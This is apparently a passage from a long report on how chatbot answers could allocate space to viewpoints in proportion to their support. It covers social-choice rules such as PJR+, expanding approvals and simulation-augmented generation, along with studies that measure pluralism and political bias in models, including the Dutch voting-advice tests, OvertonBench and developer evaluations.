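These promises are stronger than the phrase "some member" suggests, because they apply to every large enough group, including smaller groups within a larger one. Suppose 50 of 100 people agree with the same omitted statement, and the answer has four slots. The 50 can claim two slots, and under PJR+ two statements that please only one member each would meet the claim of the group as a whole. The 48 members who got nothing are still more than a quarter of the people, so they can claim a slot themselves.

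### Buying slots with a budget

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, use a procedure that always satisfies PJR+, even when people rate statements on a scale instead of simply agreeing or disagreeing. It belongs to a family called expanding approvals rules. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and a slot costs $n/k$, where $n$ is the number of people. This price is the Hare quota from the largest remainder method. The procedure then works as follows:

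1. Set a very high threshold. People approve only statements that they rate at or above it.
2. If the people who approve a statement can afford a slot between them, add it to the list and deduct the price from their budgets.
3. Otherwise lower the threshold, and continue until the list is full.

As before, suppose that out of 100 people, 50 favor the minimum wage, 30 favor training and 20 favor basic income. Each person rates five statements out of 10. There are four slots, so each slot costs 25.

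| Statement | Wage group (50) | Training group (30) | Basic income group (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Link the minimum wage to prices | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Subsidise job training | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Pay every adult a basic income | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Pay people an income while they retrain | 5 | 8 | 6 |

At a threshold of 10, the wage group buys its first statement and has 25 left. The training group buys its own and has 5 left. The basic income group has only 20, which is not enough to buy one. At 9, the wage group spends the rest of its money on a statement on linking the minimum wage to prices. The next purchase comes at 6, when the training group's remaining 5 and the basic income group's 20 together buy a statement on an income during retraining.

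D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder would all split these slots 2–1–1, with one slot for basic income. Under expanding approvals, supporters of basic income get a compromise they rate at 6, and the answer never mentions basic income. Whether this is a fault depends on the answer's purpose. Expanding approvals ensures that large groups find statements they like, but not that every viewpoint on a list is mentioned. The 2–1–1 split would probably be more useful to a reader who wants to know what people think.

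An example shows why the procedure satisfies PJR+. A group large enough to claim three slots starts with enough money to buy three. Suppose every member rates some omitted statement at 8 or more. By the time the threshold reaches 8, the group must have less than the price of one slot left, or it would have bought that statement. It has therefore spent more than the price of two slots. The group can't spend more than the price of one slot on any single statement, so it has helped buy at least three, each of which some member rated at 8 or more.

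Because the groups can be any sets of people, it also matters less how the viewpoints are divided. If a developer splits a position held by 12% of people into three variants, its supporters can still pool their budgets to buy one of ten slots, provided they rate each other's variants highly. The budgets resemble the shared debts in Phragmén's rule, but that rule needs a fixed line between approval and disapproval.

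### Simulated people in place of a survey

A chatbot rarely has ratings from real people for the question it is answering. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, which instead uses language models to imitate individuals. The paper argues that models should mirror a chosen population on questions about what people ought to do. If someone asks whether military service should be mandatory, the system might choose the user's country as the population, ask simulated residents what matters most to them and combine their replies into one answer. It would also report whose viewpoints the answer reflects.

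Asking thousands of simulated people about every question would be slow and expensive, and their replies might not fit into the model's working memory. In Kraiczy and colleagues' method, the developer therefore simulates only a random sample of the population, and for each question a program called a router selects a few of the simulations, perhaps ten, to reply.

The sample can be small because its size depends on the logarithm of the population. For a population of $N$ people, it is

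$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2kN}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for group size. Kraiczy and colleagues give the example of about 9,000 simulations for 8 billion people, with ten slots and a 5% chance of failure. They state a tolerance of three percentage points, but the formula gives about 16,000 in that case. The figure of 9,000 corresponds to a tolerance of four points. A group then needs 14% of the population, not 10%, to be sure of one slot in ten. With the same settings, a country of 340 million people would still need about 8,000 simulations.

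The guarantee for the whole population is also weaker on how highly people rate the chosen statements. In the mathematical model, ratings run from −1 to 1. If every member of a large enough group rates an omitted statement at 0.95, the theorem guarantees only statements that some member rates at about 0.30. If the shared rating is below about 0.71, it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better, but "representing 8 billion people" overstates what the proof guarantees.

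The router must choose the ten simulations before any of them has replied. It uses an embedding, a map of viewpoints on which statements that please the same people lie close together. A model that needs little compute predicts where each simulated person's reply would fall on this map. The router then runs expanding approvals on the predicted positions, using closeness in place of ratings, and only the selected simulations write replies. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the selection remains approximately proportional, but errors weaken the guarantee. Any gap between the simulations and the real people counts twice in their bound, and any error in the predicted positions counts four times.

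### The Remesh and Reddit tests

The first test used a session on Remesh, a platform for collecting opinions, in which 310 people representative of the US population discussed the campus protests of 2024. The session had only four questions, so Kraiczy and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 1,000 more on related topics. They simulated each participant with a small Llama model, which received the person's demographic details, written answers and votes on other people's statements. The second test used 992 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal dispute, and it simulated 4,567 users. The evaluation used 300 of these users to keep the checking manageable.

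For each question, the router selected between three and ten simulations, and the researchers checked whether the selection fully satisfied a distance-based version of PJR+. They compared the router with random selection and with k-means, a standard clustering method, taking the simulation closest to the centre of each cluster. The router satisfied the criterion more often than both alternatives on every dataset and at every selection size.

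Its success rate and those of the two alternatives fell as the number of slots grew. The same selection succeeded every time when it was run on the replies of every simulation, so the prediction step is probably the cause. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest that more slots give smaller groups a claim to a slot, and that small groups are more sensitive to errors in the predicted positions. This is a drawback for chatbots, since longer answers are supposed to bring in small groups.

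K-means fails for a more basic reason: it looks for distinct clusters regardless of their size. Suppose four of six people hold the same view and the other two each hold a different one. With three slots, k-means picks one person from each view. PJR+ entitles the group of four to two slots because they make up two thirds of the total. K-means comes closer to Overton pluralism, described in the opening section, which requires only that each view appears.

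Two examples from the Remesh test show why neither aim is always better. In one, about 80% of the simulated people agreed that pension fund managers may consider ethics if it slightly reduces returns. With four slots, a group needs 25% to have a claim to one, so the opponents had no claim, and the router chose four nearly identical statements in favour. K-means included one opponent and failed the PJR+ test, but most readers would still find its list more informative. If only the two sides counted, three statements in favour and one against would also satisfy PJR+, and Sainte-Laguë would produce that split.

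The other question was whether students should be allowed to set up protest camps on university property. This time k-means chose four statements against the camps, while the router chose two against and two that supported them under certain conditions.

These experiments measure how well the selected replies represent the other simulations, not real people, and the difference could be large. When a real Reddit user judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the simulation of that user reached the opposite verdict 87% of the time, counting only cases where both gave a clear verdict. If the simulations omit a minority opinion in this way, no selection rule can restore it.

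The tests also don't cover SAGE's last step, combining the replies into an answer, which Kraiczy and colleagues leave to future work. A model that receives three statements in favour and one against could still give each side half the text, or reduce the opposing statement to a clause. Printing the selected replies as bullet points would preserve the proportions, but the answer might be repetitive.

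### Writing statements instead of choosing them

The router can only select replies that individual simulations would give. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a process in which a language model writes new statements for whole groups. The process uses generative queries to produce a statement for a group, and discriminative queries to predict how much a particular person would like a given statement.

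For 100 people and four slots, the process selects a group of 25 people and a statement, chosen so that the least satisfied member likes the statement as much as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 25 people aside and repeats the search among the rest. If the queries are accurate, the result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that each statement represents an equal number of people, and no group of 25 could find another statement that every member likes more than any member likes the statement representing them.

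In the inequality example, the last 25 people would be the 20 supporters of a basic income and 5 supporters of training. The best option for them on a fixed list is an income during retraining. A language model might write something they prefer, such as a proposal for a basic income that starts with people in training. This is an advantage over apportionment and SAGE's router, but the model can also attribute views to people that they don't hold. How well the new statement represents them depends on how accurately the discriminative queries predict their reactions.

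Limiting the number of statements also leaves their length open, so four slots could produce a very long answer. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead. A user can ask for an answer of at most 100 words, and the process decides how many statements to divide them among, which is close to sharing out airtime. The process also allows for errors in the queries while still guaranteeing approximately proportional representation. Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, which uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query.

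Writing good statements for many possible groups takes many calls to a language model. Kraiczy and colleagues consider this too slow for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds. The method would suit common questions, because a developer could prepare the statements in advance.

### Reducing many rankings to a few

The methods so far choose statements for an answer, but developers can also try to preserve the variety of opinion earlier, by reducing many raters' rankings to a few that can guide training. Besides the two requirements described in the opening section, Halpern and colleagues study a third, which resembles justified representation. If 300 of 1,000 people have the same top three answers, in any order, then at least three of ten final rankings must also have those answers as their top three. Some set of final rankings always meets this requirement, but choosing them one at a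 time can lead to a point where no choice of the remaining rankings would meet it.

The requirement for head-to-head comparisons can be impossible to meet because its demands can form loops. Suppose four rankings have to be reduced to two. If all four people prefer X to Y, both final rankings must put X above Y, and if only two people do, at least one must. Each demand can be met separately, but no ranking can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Each final ranking must therefore break at least one demand in every loop, and the other must meet it. Halpern and colleagues construct a case with 24 answers and several linked loops in which no two final rankings meet every demand. They prove that such cases exist whenever there are at least two final rankings and at least two more original rankings than final ones.

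These cases may be rare. In an exhaustive search for the reduction from four rankings to two, the researchers found no failures with seven or fewer answers. Relaxing the requirement also helps, but the result may not be useful. If it takes twice as many people to create each demand, a developer can meet every demand without looking at the raters' preferences, by using any ranking for half of the final set and its reverse for the other half.

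All three requirements can hold at once when the answers lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, a pattern called single-peaked preferences. Preferences about how high the minimum wage should be probably come close to this pattern. The choice between a higher minimum wage, job training and a basic income has no such natural order, so a developer could not rely on being able to meet all three requirements there.

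## How closely do current models' answers follow the spread of opinion?

Existing measurements suggest that chatbots follow the spread of opinion only loosely. The clearest figures come from tests of voting advice, in which chatbots recommend a few parties far too often and almost never mention others. Researchers have also counted how many viewpoints answers cover, and the average answer leaves out more than half. No published test seems to compare how much text each viewpoint gets in an answer with how much support that viewpoint has.

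### The Dutch voting-advice test

In October 2025, a week before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. Its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters to parties. The exact number of voter profiles used is unclear. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, but Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports a total of 1,500, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties.

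The chatbots had to name the three parties that best matched each profile. The table compares how often each party came first, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), with the poll figures in Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). The last column is based on the assumption that each party had the same number of profiles.

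| Party | First choice of chatbots | Opinion polls | Share of test voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVV (far right) | 30% | 20% | 6.7% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | 25% | 16% | 6.7% |
| Other 13 parties together | about 45% | 64% | 86.7% |

One of the four chatbots put PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 80% of cases. Together, the four almost never chose the Christian Democrats or the Farmer-Citizen Movement, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

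Most people don't yet plan to ask AI how to vote. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports survey results in which 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### Polls or the voters' own positions?

The chatbots recommended PVV one and a half times as often as they should have based on the polls, and four and a half times as often as they should have based on the test voters.

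The second comparison is the right one for this test. The chatbot's task was to find the party closest to the views each test voter had described, so a party's popularity with other people is irrelevant. This task resembles steerable pluralism.

The table also gives a minimum for the number of mismatches. Even if every PVV profile got PVV as its first choice, those profiles would account for only 6.7 of the 30 percentage points, so more than three quarters of the PVV recommendations must have gone to profiles built for other parties. The same calculation for both leading parties shows that the chatbots sent at least 40% of all test voters to one of the two when their profile belonged to another party.

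Some of these mismatches may be minor. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that AI can fail to distinguish parties with similar views on most issues. A voter whose profile fits a small right-wing party may agree with PVV almost as much. But most of the errors favoured two parties, and random confusion between similar parties would have spread them more widely.

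Poll shares would be a sensible benchmark if the test voters were a representative sample of the Dutch public, because correct advice would then roughly match the polls, provided that people vote for the party closest to their views. Polls are also more relevant when the user reveals little. XYZ.pl's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes a Spanish test in which researchers at the Open University of Catalonia made more than 1,200 queries such as "Who should I vote for if I am worried about unemployment?" The governing centre-left party, PSOE, consistently received the most recommendations. That question has no correct answer, so the best available comparison is probably with how people worried about unemployment vote.

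### Would D'Hondt distort as much?

D'Hondt also favours large parties, but it wouldn't have produced this result from the test voters. With equal support, all 15 parties would get ten seats each in the 150-seat parliament.

By Janson's bias formula, a party polling at 20% in a field of 15 parties gains one seat on average. That would take PVV from 20% of the votes to 20.7% of the seats. The chatbots' 30% for PVV is 10 points above the polls, about fifteen times the gain under the formula.

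In a short answer, however, D'Hondt can distort the shares by a similar amount. Suppose the other 13 parties had 13, 11, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 percent. With ten slots, D'Hondt would give PVV three and GroenLinks-PvdA two, and nine parties would get none. Sainte-Laguë would give the two largest parties two each and leave seven parties with none.

The resemblance probably doesn't mean that chatbots do anything like D'Hondt. That method depends only on how much support each party has, but the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. D'Hondt's bias is also predictable, whereas van der Burgt said that nobody outside the companies can work out why a chatbot gives a certain answer.

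### Tests during the 2026 elections

In Denmark, models' recommendations were also concentrated on a few parties, but not always the biggest ones. In February and March 2026, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to an election questionnaire and asked several models to recommend parties for them. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never chose the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre (the Liberal Party) as any voter's first choice.

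The researchers also had the models answer the questionnaire themselves. All of them landed at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Neither party was among those the models over-recommended, but Liberal Alliance, on the economic right, was. A model's own leaning therefore seems to be a poor predictor of which parties it will recommend.

In Hungary, the civil liberties group Liberties tested ChatGPT and Gemini with sets of beliefs that matched party positions. Its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (Liberties, 2026), concludes that neither gives reliable guidance. A third experiment took place in the last week of Japan's February campaign. Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, says the models' party recommendations depended on which sources they could access. If that holds elsewhere, a party could lose recommendations, however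 much support it has, because its website or friendly newspapers block AI companies.

The Dutch authority has since repeated its test. *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), a government memo, sets the new study's presentation for 12 March 2026, shortly before municipal elections. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email company Beeble, reports that fewer than 1% of the recommendations from five chatbots mentioned a local party, although such parties often win a large part of the vote. The post is a second-hand account from a company with a product to sell, so the figure needs checking against the study itself. If a model has no information about a party, it can't give that party any share of its answers, whichever rounding rule is used.

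### How many viewpoints an answer covers

Voting advice reduces an answer to a party name. The largest test of ordinary written answers is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The 60 questions covered subjects such as gun control, religion and family.

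Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their view and rated how well the answers from eight models represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint.

An answer covers a viewpoint if the group holding that viewpoint gives the answer an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's score is the fraction of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over all questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so the models typically covered a little over two of about six viewpoints.

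Combining the models' answers raises the score to 0.687, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covers it. Almost a third of the viewpoints were still missing from every answer, so asking several chatbots would not reliably reveal the full range.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The gun control question had six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation while keeping gun rights. An answer covering only these two viewpoints scores 2/6, or 0.33, on the unweighted version and about 0.66 on the weighted one.

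The average weighted score was 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Models therefore often failed to satisfy even the most popular viewpoint, which suggests that they don't simply repeat the majority's opinion. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents them, making an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

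Coverage of small groups is also hard to measure. With about 60 participants per question, only about three people hold a viewpoint shared by 5%, and their ratings alone decide whether it counts as covered. Averaging over 60 questions reduces this noise somewhat, but the result for any one rare viewpoint is unreliable.

The ranking of models also depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 questions about US political disputes and had the lowest weighted score on the other 45. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current models. Updating the scores should be fairly inexpensive, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings well enough to rank the models in nearly the same order.

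### Why coverage is not proportion

Coverage shows whether a viewpoint appears in recognisable form, but not how much space it gets. Take the inequality survey from the opening section, with its 55–20–15–10 split. If one bullet point is enough for a group to feel mostly represented, four possible ten-point answers score as follows:

| Points for wage, training, basic income, tax cuts | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Gallagher index |
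|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0–0–0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 37.1 |
| 6–2–1–1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 3–3–2–2 | 1 | 1 | 20.6 |
| 1–1–1–7 | 1 | 1 | 53.6 |

The last answer gives seven points to the least popular proposal. It is less proportional than an answer with only one viewpoint, yet its coverage is perfect. Weighting by support doesn't help, because the weights only affect the penalty for leaving a viewpoint out.

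Ratings probably depend somewhat on how much space a view gets. A group whose position gets one clause after nine paragraphs of opposing arguments may not give the answer a 4. This makes the coverage score sensitive to very small shares, but it cannot penalise a share that is too large.

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation, because its score counts all perspectives equally, however many people hold them. It contains 2,941 debatable questions, each with several reference answers written from different perspectives. To score a chatbot's answer, a second language model reads it and estimates how likely each reference answer is. A reference answer is easier to predict if the chatbot has already explained the same perspective. The score averages these estimates across the perspectives. Most of the models tested recognised that a question was disputed, but they varied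 widely in how fully they presented the different sides.

### Asking for one answer many times

Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer, so researchers test for it using surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to compare the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. One OpenAI model gave more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden, although the public was divided at the time. The earlier formula for feedback training would predict this concentration on one answer.

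That model is very old, but a more recent comparison still shows a large gap. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human responses. A score of 100 means that a model's predicted distribution matches the human one perfectly, and 0 means that it is no better than assuming an equal split among the options. The best model scored 40.8. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion is divided. A proportional answer would differ most from the popular view on those divided questions.

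Both studies use questions with fixed options. A chatbot answering freely may avoid choosing, or discuss several positions at once, so a model that always picks the same option in a survey could still write a balanced paragraph.

### The developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies have mostly tested whether a model treats the political left and right alike, not whether its answers follow the spread of opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an argument that a Democratic policy is better, and the other for an argument that a Republican policy is better. A Claude model then grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

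A proportional scheme would not change the correct result for such a pair, because each user has asked for one side and should get a full-length argument for it, even if one policy has 80% support and the other 20%. A model could also pass every pair and still give all ten points to one party when someone asks neutrally which policy is better. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28% of cases, but this measure counts a brief acknowledgement the same as a long one.

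OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring how much space each view gets. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its five criteria is asymmetric coverage, or emphasising one perspective and neglecting others where several are legitimate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias overall than its earlier models. But the grader, another language model, has no figures for how many people hold each view when it judges whether the emphasis is lopsided, so it could score down a proportional answer, such as one that gives 55% of its text to a view held by 55% of people.

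Trying to appear neutral may also conflict with covering more viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with people's judgements of political slant and found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, the pattern could easily be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because a vague centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

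### The missing measurement of airtime

None of these tests compares how much of a single answer each viewpoint gets with how much support that viewpoint has. That comparison would require a neutral question, a survey on it, and a way to assign each sentence to a viewpoint. Majer and colleagues have done something similar for book reviews. Sentences about political questions would be harder to assign. "A higher minimum wage helps workers but may cost jobs" includes a point for each side, and a paragraph can describe a position at length and then reject it.

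OvertonBench already has much of the data needed to compare models' answers with the spread of opinion, including eight models' answers to 60 questions and the size of each opinion group. Researchers could count the words given to each viewpoint without running another survey. But with about 60 people per question, the margin of error on a 61% majority is about 12 percentage points, or more than one slot in a ten-point answer. The data could therefore reveal a large mismatch, such as a majority view getting a tenth of the text, but it is too imprecise to determine whether that view should get six slots or seven.

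## What should count as support for a viewpoint?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, already asks for something close to proportional answers. It tells models to describe significant views fairly and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This wording is from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to this rule.

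A claim can be widely accepted but poorly supported by evidence, or the reverse. OpenAI doesn't explain how a model should combine acceptance and evidential support.

### Acceptance and evidence

Suppose 60% of a country's people think food from genetically modified crops is unsafe, but given the research, there is only a 6% chance that they are right. The share of an answer given to the "unsafe" view then depends on how the developer uses these two numbers.

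| Calculation | Share of the answer for "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 60% |
| Average of acceptance and evidence | 33% |
| Acceptance multiplied by evidence, rescaled so that both views total 100% | 9% |
| Evidence only | 6% |

Both the average and the product are reasonable readings of OpenAI's sentence. The product has the clear advantage of leaving a 70–30 split in public opinion unchanged when the evidence favours neither side, while the average moves it to 60–40. The product also mostly follows the evidence when the evidence is nearly conclusive, but it handles new findings poorly. A new finding that is 94% likely to be true but accepted by only 1% of people would get just 14% of the answer.

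OpenAI also gives models separate guidance for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, they should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but they should clearly call violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, wrong. This suggests measuring support by evidence on factual questions and by acceptance on moral ones, but OpenAI doesn't connect this guidance to the rule on attention. Many questions are also partly factual and partly moral. For example, whether euthanasia should be legal depends partly on whether safeguards against abuse work, which is a factual matter.

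OpenAI's sample answers don't look proportional. The one on raising taxes on the wealthy has 54 words in favour and 64 against, with no figures on how many people hold either view. Another, on affirmative action, gives each side one sentence.

The lack of a formula may be deliberate. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it uses rubrics to guide models in grey areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It also argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. This is sensible general guidance, but an apportionment method needs numbers.

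*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that popular opinion seemed to determine both which views received attention and which were treated as true in the first version of the Model Spec. It also includes a proposal to make models much more aware of the difference between facts and values.

### Six possible measures

At least six measures of support could supply the numbers. The table shows what each would probably give on the two questions above, assuming 70% of the public favour legal euthanasia.

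| Measure | Is food from genetically modified crops safe? | Should euthanasia be legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | Six points in ten for "unsafe" | Seven points in ten for "yes" |
| Share of experts | Nearly all for "safe" | Depends on who counts as an expert |
| Strength of evidence | Nearly all for "safe" | Figures only for factual claims about the effects |
| Prominence in reliable sources | Mostly "safe" | Follows the published debate |
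| Frequency in training data | Follows how much each side writes | Follows how much each side writes |
| Votes cast | Usually no vote to count | A figure only where there has been a referendum |

Support can be measured as the share of the public that holds a viewpoint, estimated by surveying a representative sample. This measure counts everyone equally, and anyone can check the figure. But people often know little about technical questions, and a survey's wording can change its result. Also, most questions people ask a chatbot have never been in a survey.

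Surveys of experts fix the first problem on factual questions, but someone has to decide who is an expert. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers all have relevant knowledge about euthanasia, but none has special authority over whether it is right. People's beliefs can also affect which field they enter. Theologians are more likely than physicists to believe in God, for example, partly because believers are more likely to study theology.

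The share of experts who accept a claim is also different from the strength of the evidence for it. If every expert thinks a claim is 60% likely, they will all say yes in a yes-or-no survey, which gives 100% agreement. To measure the evidence directly, we have to estimate the probability that the claim is true, using systematic reviews where they exist. Where there are none, the estimate has to come from the model, so the model sets the weights that are supposed to constrain it.

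Wikipedia's due weight policy requires editors to represent viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in published, reliable sources, regardless of how common those views are among editors or the general public. This standard works for both kinds of question, and readers can compare an article with its citations. But prominence isn't a simple count, and the published debate overrepresents people who write for a living. A chatbot also answers in seconds with nobody there to object, whereas Wikipedia's editors can argue for weeks about the weight of a paragraph.

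If the developer doesn't choose a measure of support, the default is how often each viewpoint appears in the training data, although feedback training then changes the result. A developer could measure this frequency by sorting a sample of documents by viewpoint. But this counts texts rather than people, so someone who posts a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of someone who posts once. An article refuting a claim may also count as another mention of it. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI affects social norms, accepts the objection that "distributions are not norms" but argues that the way people use language still carries traces of their norms. Frequency therefore gives some information about moral views, but it is a poor estimate of how many people hold them.

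Votes have an official count and real consequences, but they usually cover a package of issues or one particular wording. They also leave out people who didn't vote. If a referendum passes by 52% to 48% on a turnout of 60%, only 31% of the electorate voted for it and 29% against it.

The strength of the evidence is the best of these measures for factual questions, because readers want to know what is true. A representative survey seems best for moral questions, with prominence in reliable sources as a fallback for both.

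### Mirroring a population on moral questions

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, the paper that proposes simulating members of a population, argues for counting people on moral questions. It says that when a question has no correct answer to check against, the main danger is a loss of agency rather than an error, because a model can steer users towards a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. It recommends that the model mirror a disclosed population, which the user may be able to change, and state how representative the answer is.

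The argument depends on whether a model steers people less by reporting a population's views than by giving its own verdict. Someone who learns that 80% of their neighbours disagree with them may feel pressure to conform, even if the model recommends nothing. Disclosing whose views are being reported helps, because a user can discount the views of a population they don't identify with. A model's own verdict is harder to discount if the user can't see where it came from.

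Another difficulty is deciding which questions the method covers. "Should I vaccinate my child?" asks what someone ought to do, but the answer depends mainly on medical facts. A system that treated it purely as a moral question would repeat any medical errors common in the population. Some majorities have supported slavery or persecution, so a developer would probably want an exception like OpenAI's for fundamental rights. But deciding what the exception covers requires some of the moral judgement that mirroring was supposed to avoid.

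Reporting what a population thinks can also turn into telling people what to do. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a system that generates cultural norms to guide a model's advice. The paper warns that such guidance could make a country seem culturally uniform or treat a common practice as an obligation. Some recognised practices also perpetuate discrimination. The paper recommends letting users explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice that relies on it. Proportional answers would reduce the risk of making a country seem uniform, because they include its minority views.

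*What ought AI do?*, a sociology article that draws on the late work of Georg Simmel, criticises collective alignment, a related idea that OpenAI introduced in an August 2025 paper. The article objects to the "external version of the ought" that AI developers adopt in this way. A similar objection applies to mirroring. A survey can show users what other people think they should do, but it can't give them a reason to agree.

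Consent also matters. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation or without accountability, or treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. The paper is about policymaking, but its argument seems to apply to chatbots too. If a chatbot cites simulated members of a religious minority, real members may have no way to correct it.

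The method is also technically incomplete. Kraiczy and colleagues, who developed its procedure for choosing which simulations to consult, warn against using that procedure alone. They say a trustworthy system would also need faithful simulation, estimates of confidence and a suitable interface, among other things.

### Town, country or world

The choice of population can matter more than the choice of rounding rule. Suppose a user asks whether military service should be mandatory. People aged 18 to 25 make up 12% of the country's adults, and 20% of them favour it, compared with 60% of other adults. In the user's town, which has a large army base, 80% are in favour.

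| Reference population | In favour | Ten points, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 to 25 | 20% | 2–8 |
| All adults in the country | 55% | 6–4 |
| All adults in the town | 80% | 8–2 |

With only two viewpoints, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder give the same result, since both round to the nearest whole number. Changing the population moves up to six of the ten points.

Counting support across a larger population also removes local views. If half of a town's 20,000 adults hold a position that nobody elsewhere shares, they make up 0.1% of a country with 10 million adults. That is far too little for a place in a ten-point answer, even when the question is about the town's own affairs.

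A developer measuring support across the world can give equal weight to each person or to each country. Suppose the world had two countries, one with 100 million people, of whom 30% favour legal euthanasia, and one with 10 million, of whom 90% do. Counting people gives about 35% in favour, while averaging the two countries gives 60%. Counting people treats each person equally, but a few very large countries would then dominate many answers.

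A reasonable default is to measure support among the people who would have to live with the decision. That means the town for a new bypass and the country for conscription, although young adults could argue that they bear most of the burden of the latter. Where the choice of population is unclear, the chatbot could give figures for two. Letting users choose also helps, but some will pick a population that already agrees with them.

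A model may not use any consistent population if the developer doesn't specify one. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested this by asking models to rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If a model rates a claim 2 out of 6 as a man and 4 as a woman, no mixture of men and women could produce a rating of 5 for the average person. A stricter test required the same mixture to explain the average person's ratings for every claim on a topic.

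Neumann and colleagues applied the tests to six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average view. Only 19 of the 96 combinations were consistent with a fixed mixture. LLaMA 3's answers on illegal immigration fitted a fixed mixture only if men made up at least 95% of the population. Asking a model for "the average opinion" therefore doesn't reliably produce the opinion of any identifiable population.

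### How accurate are simulated opinion polls?

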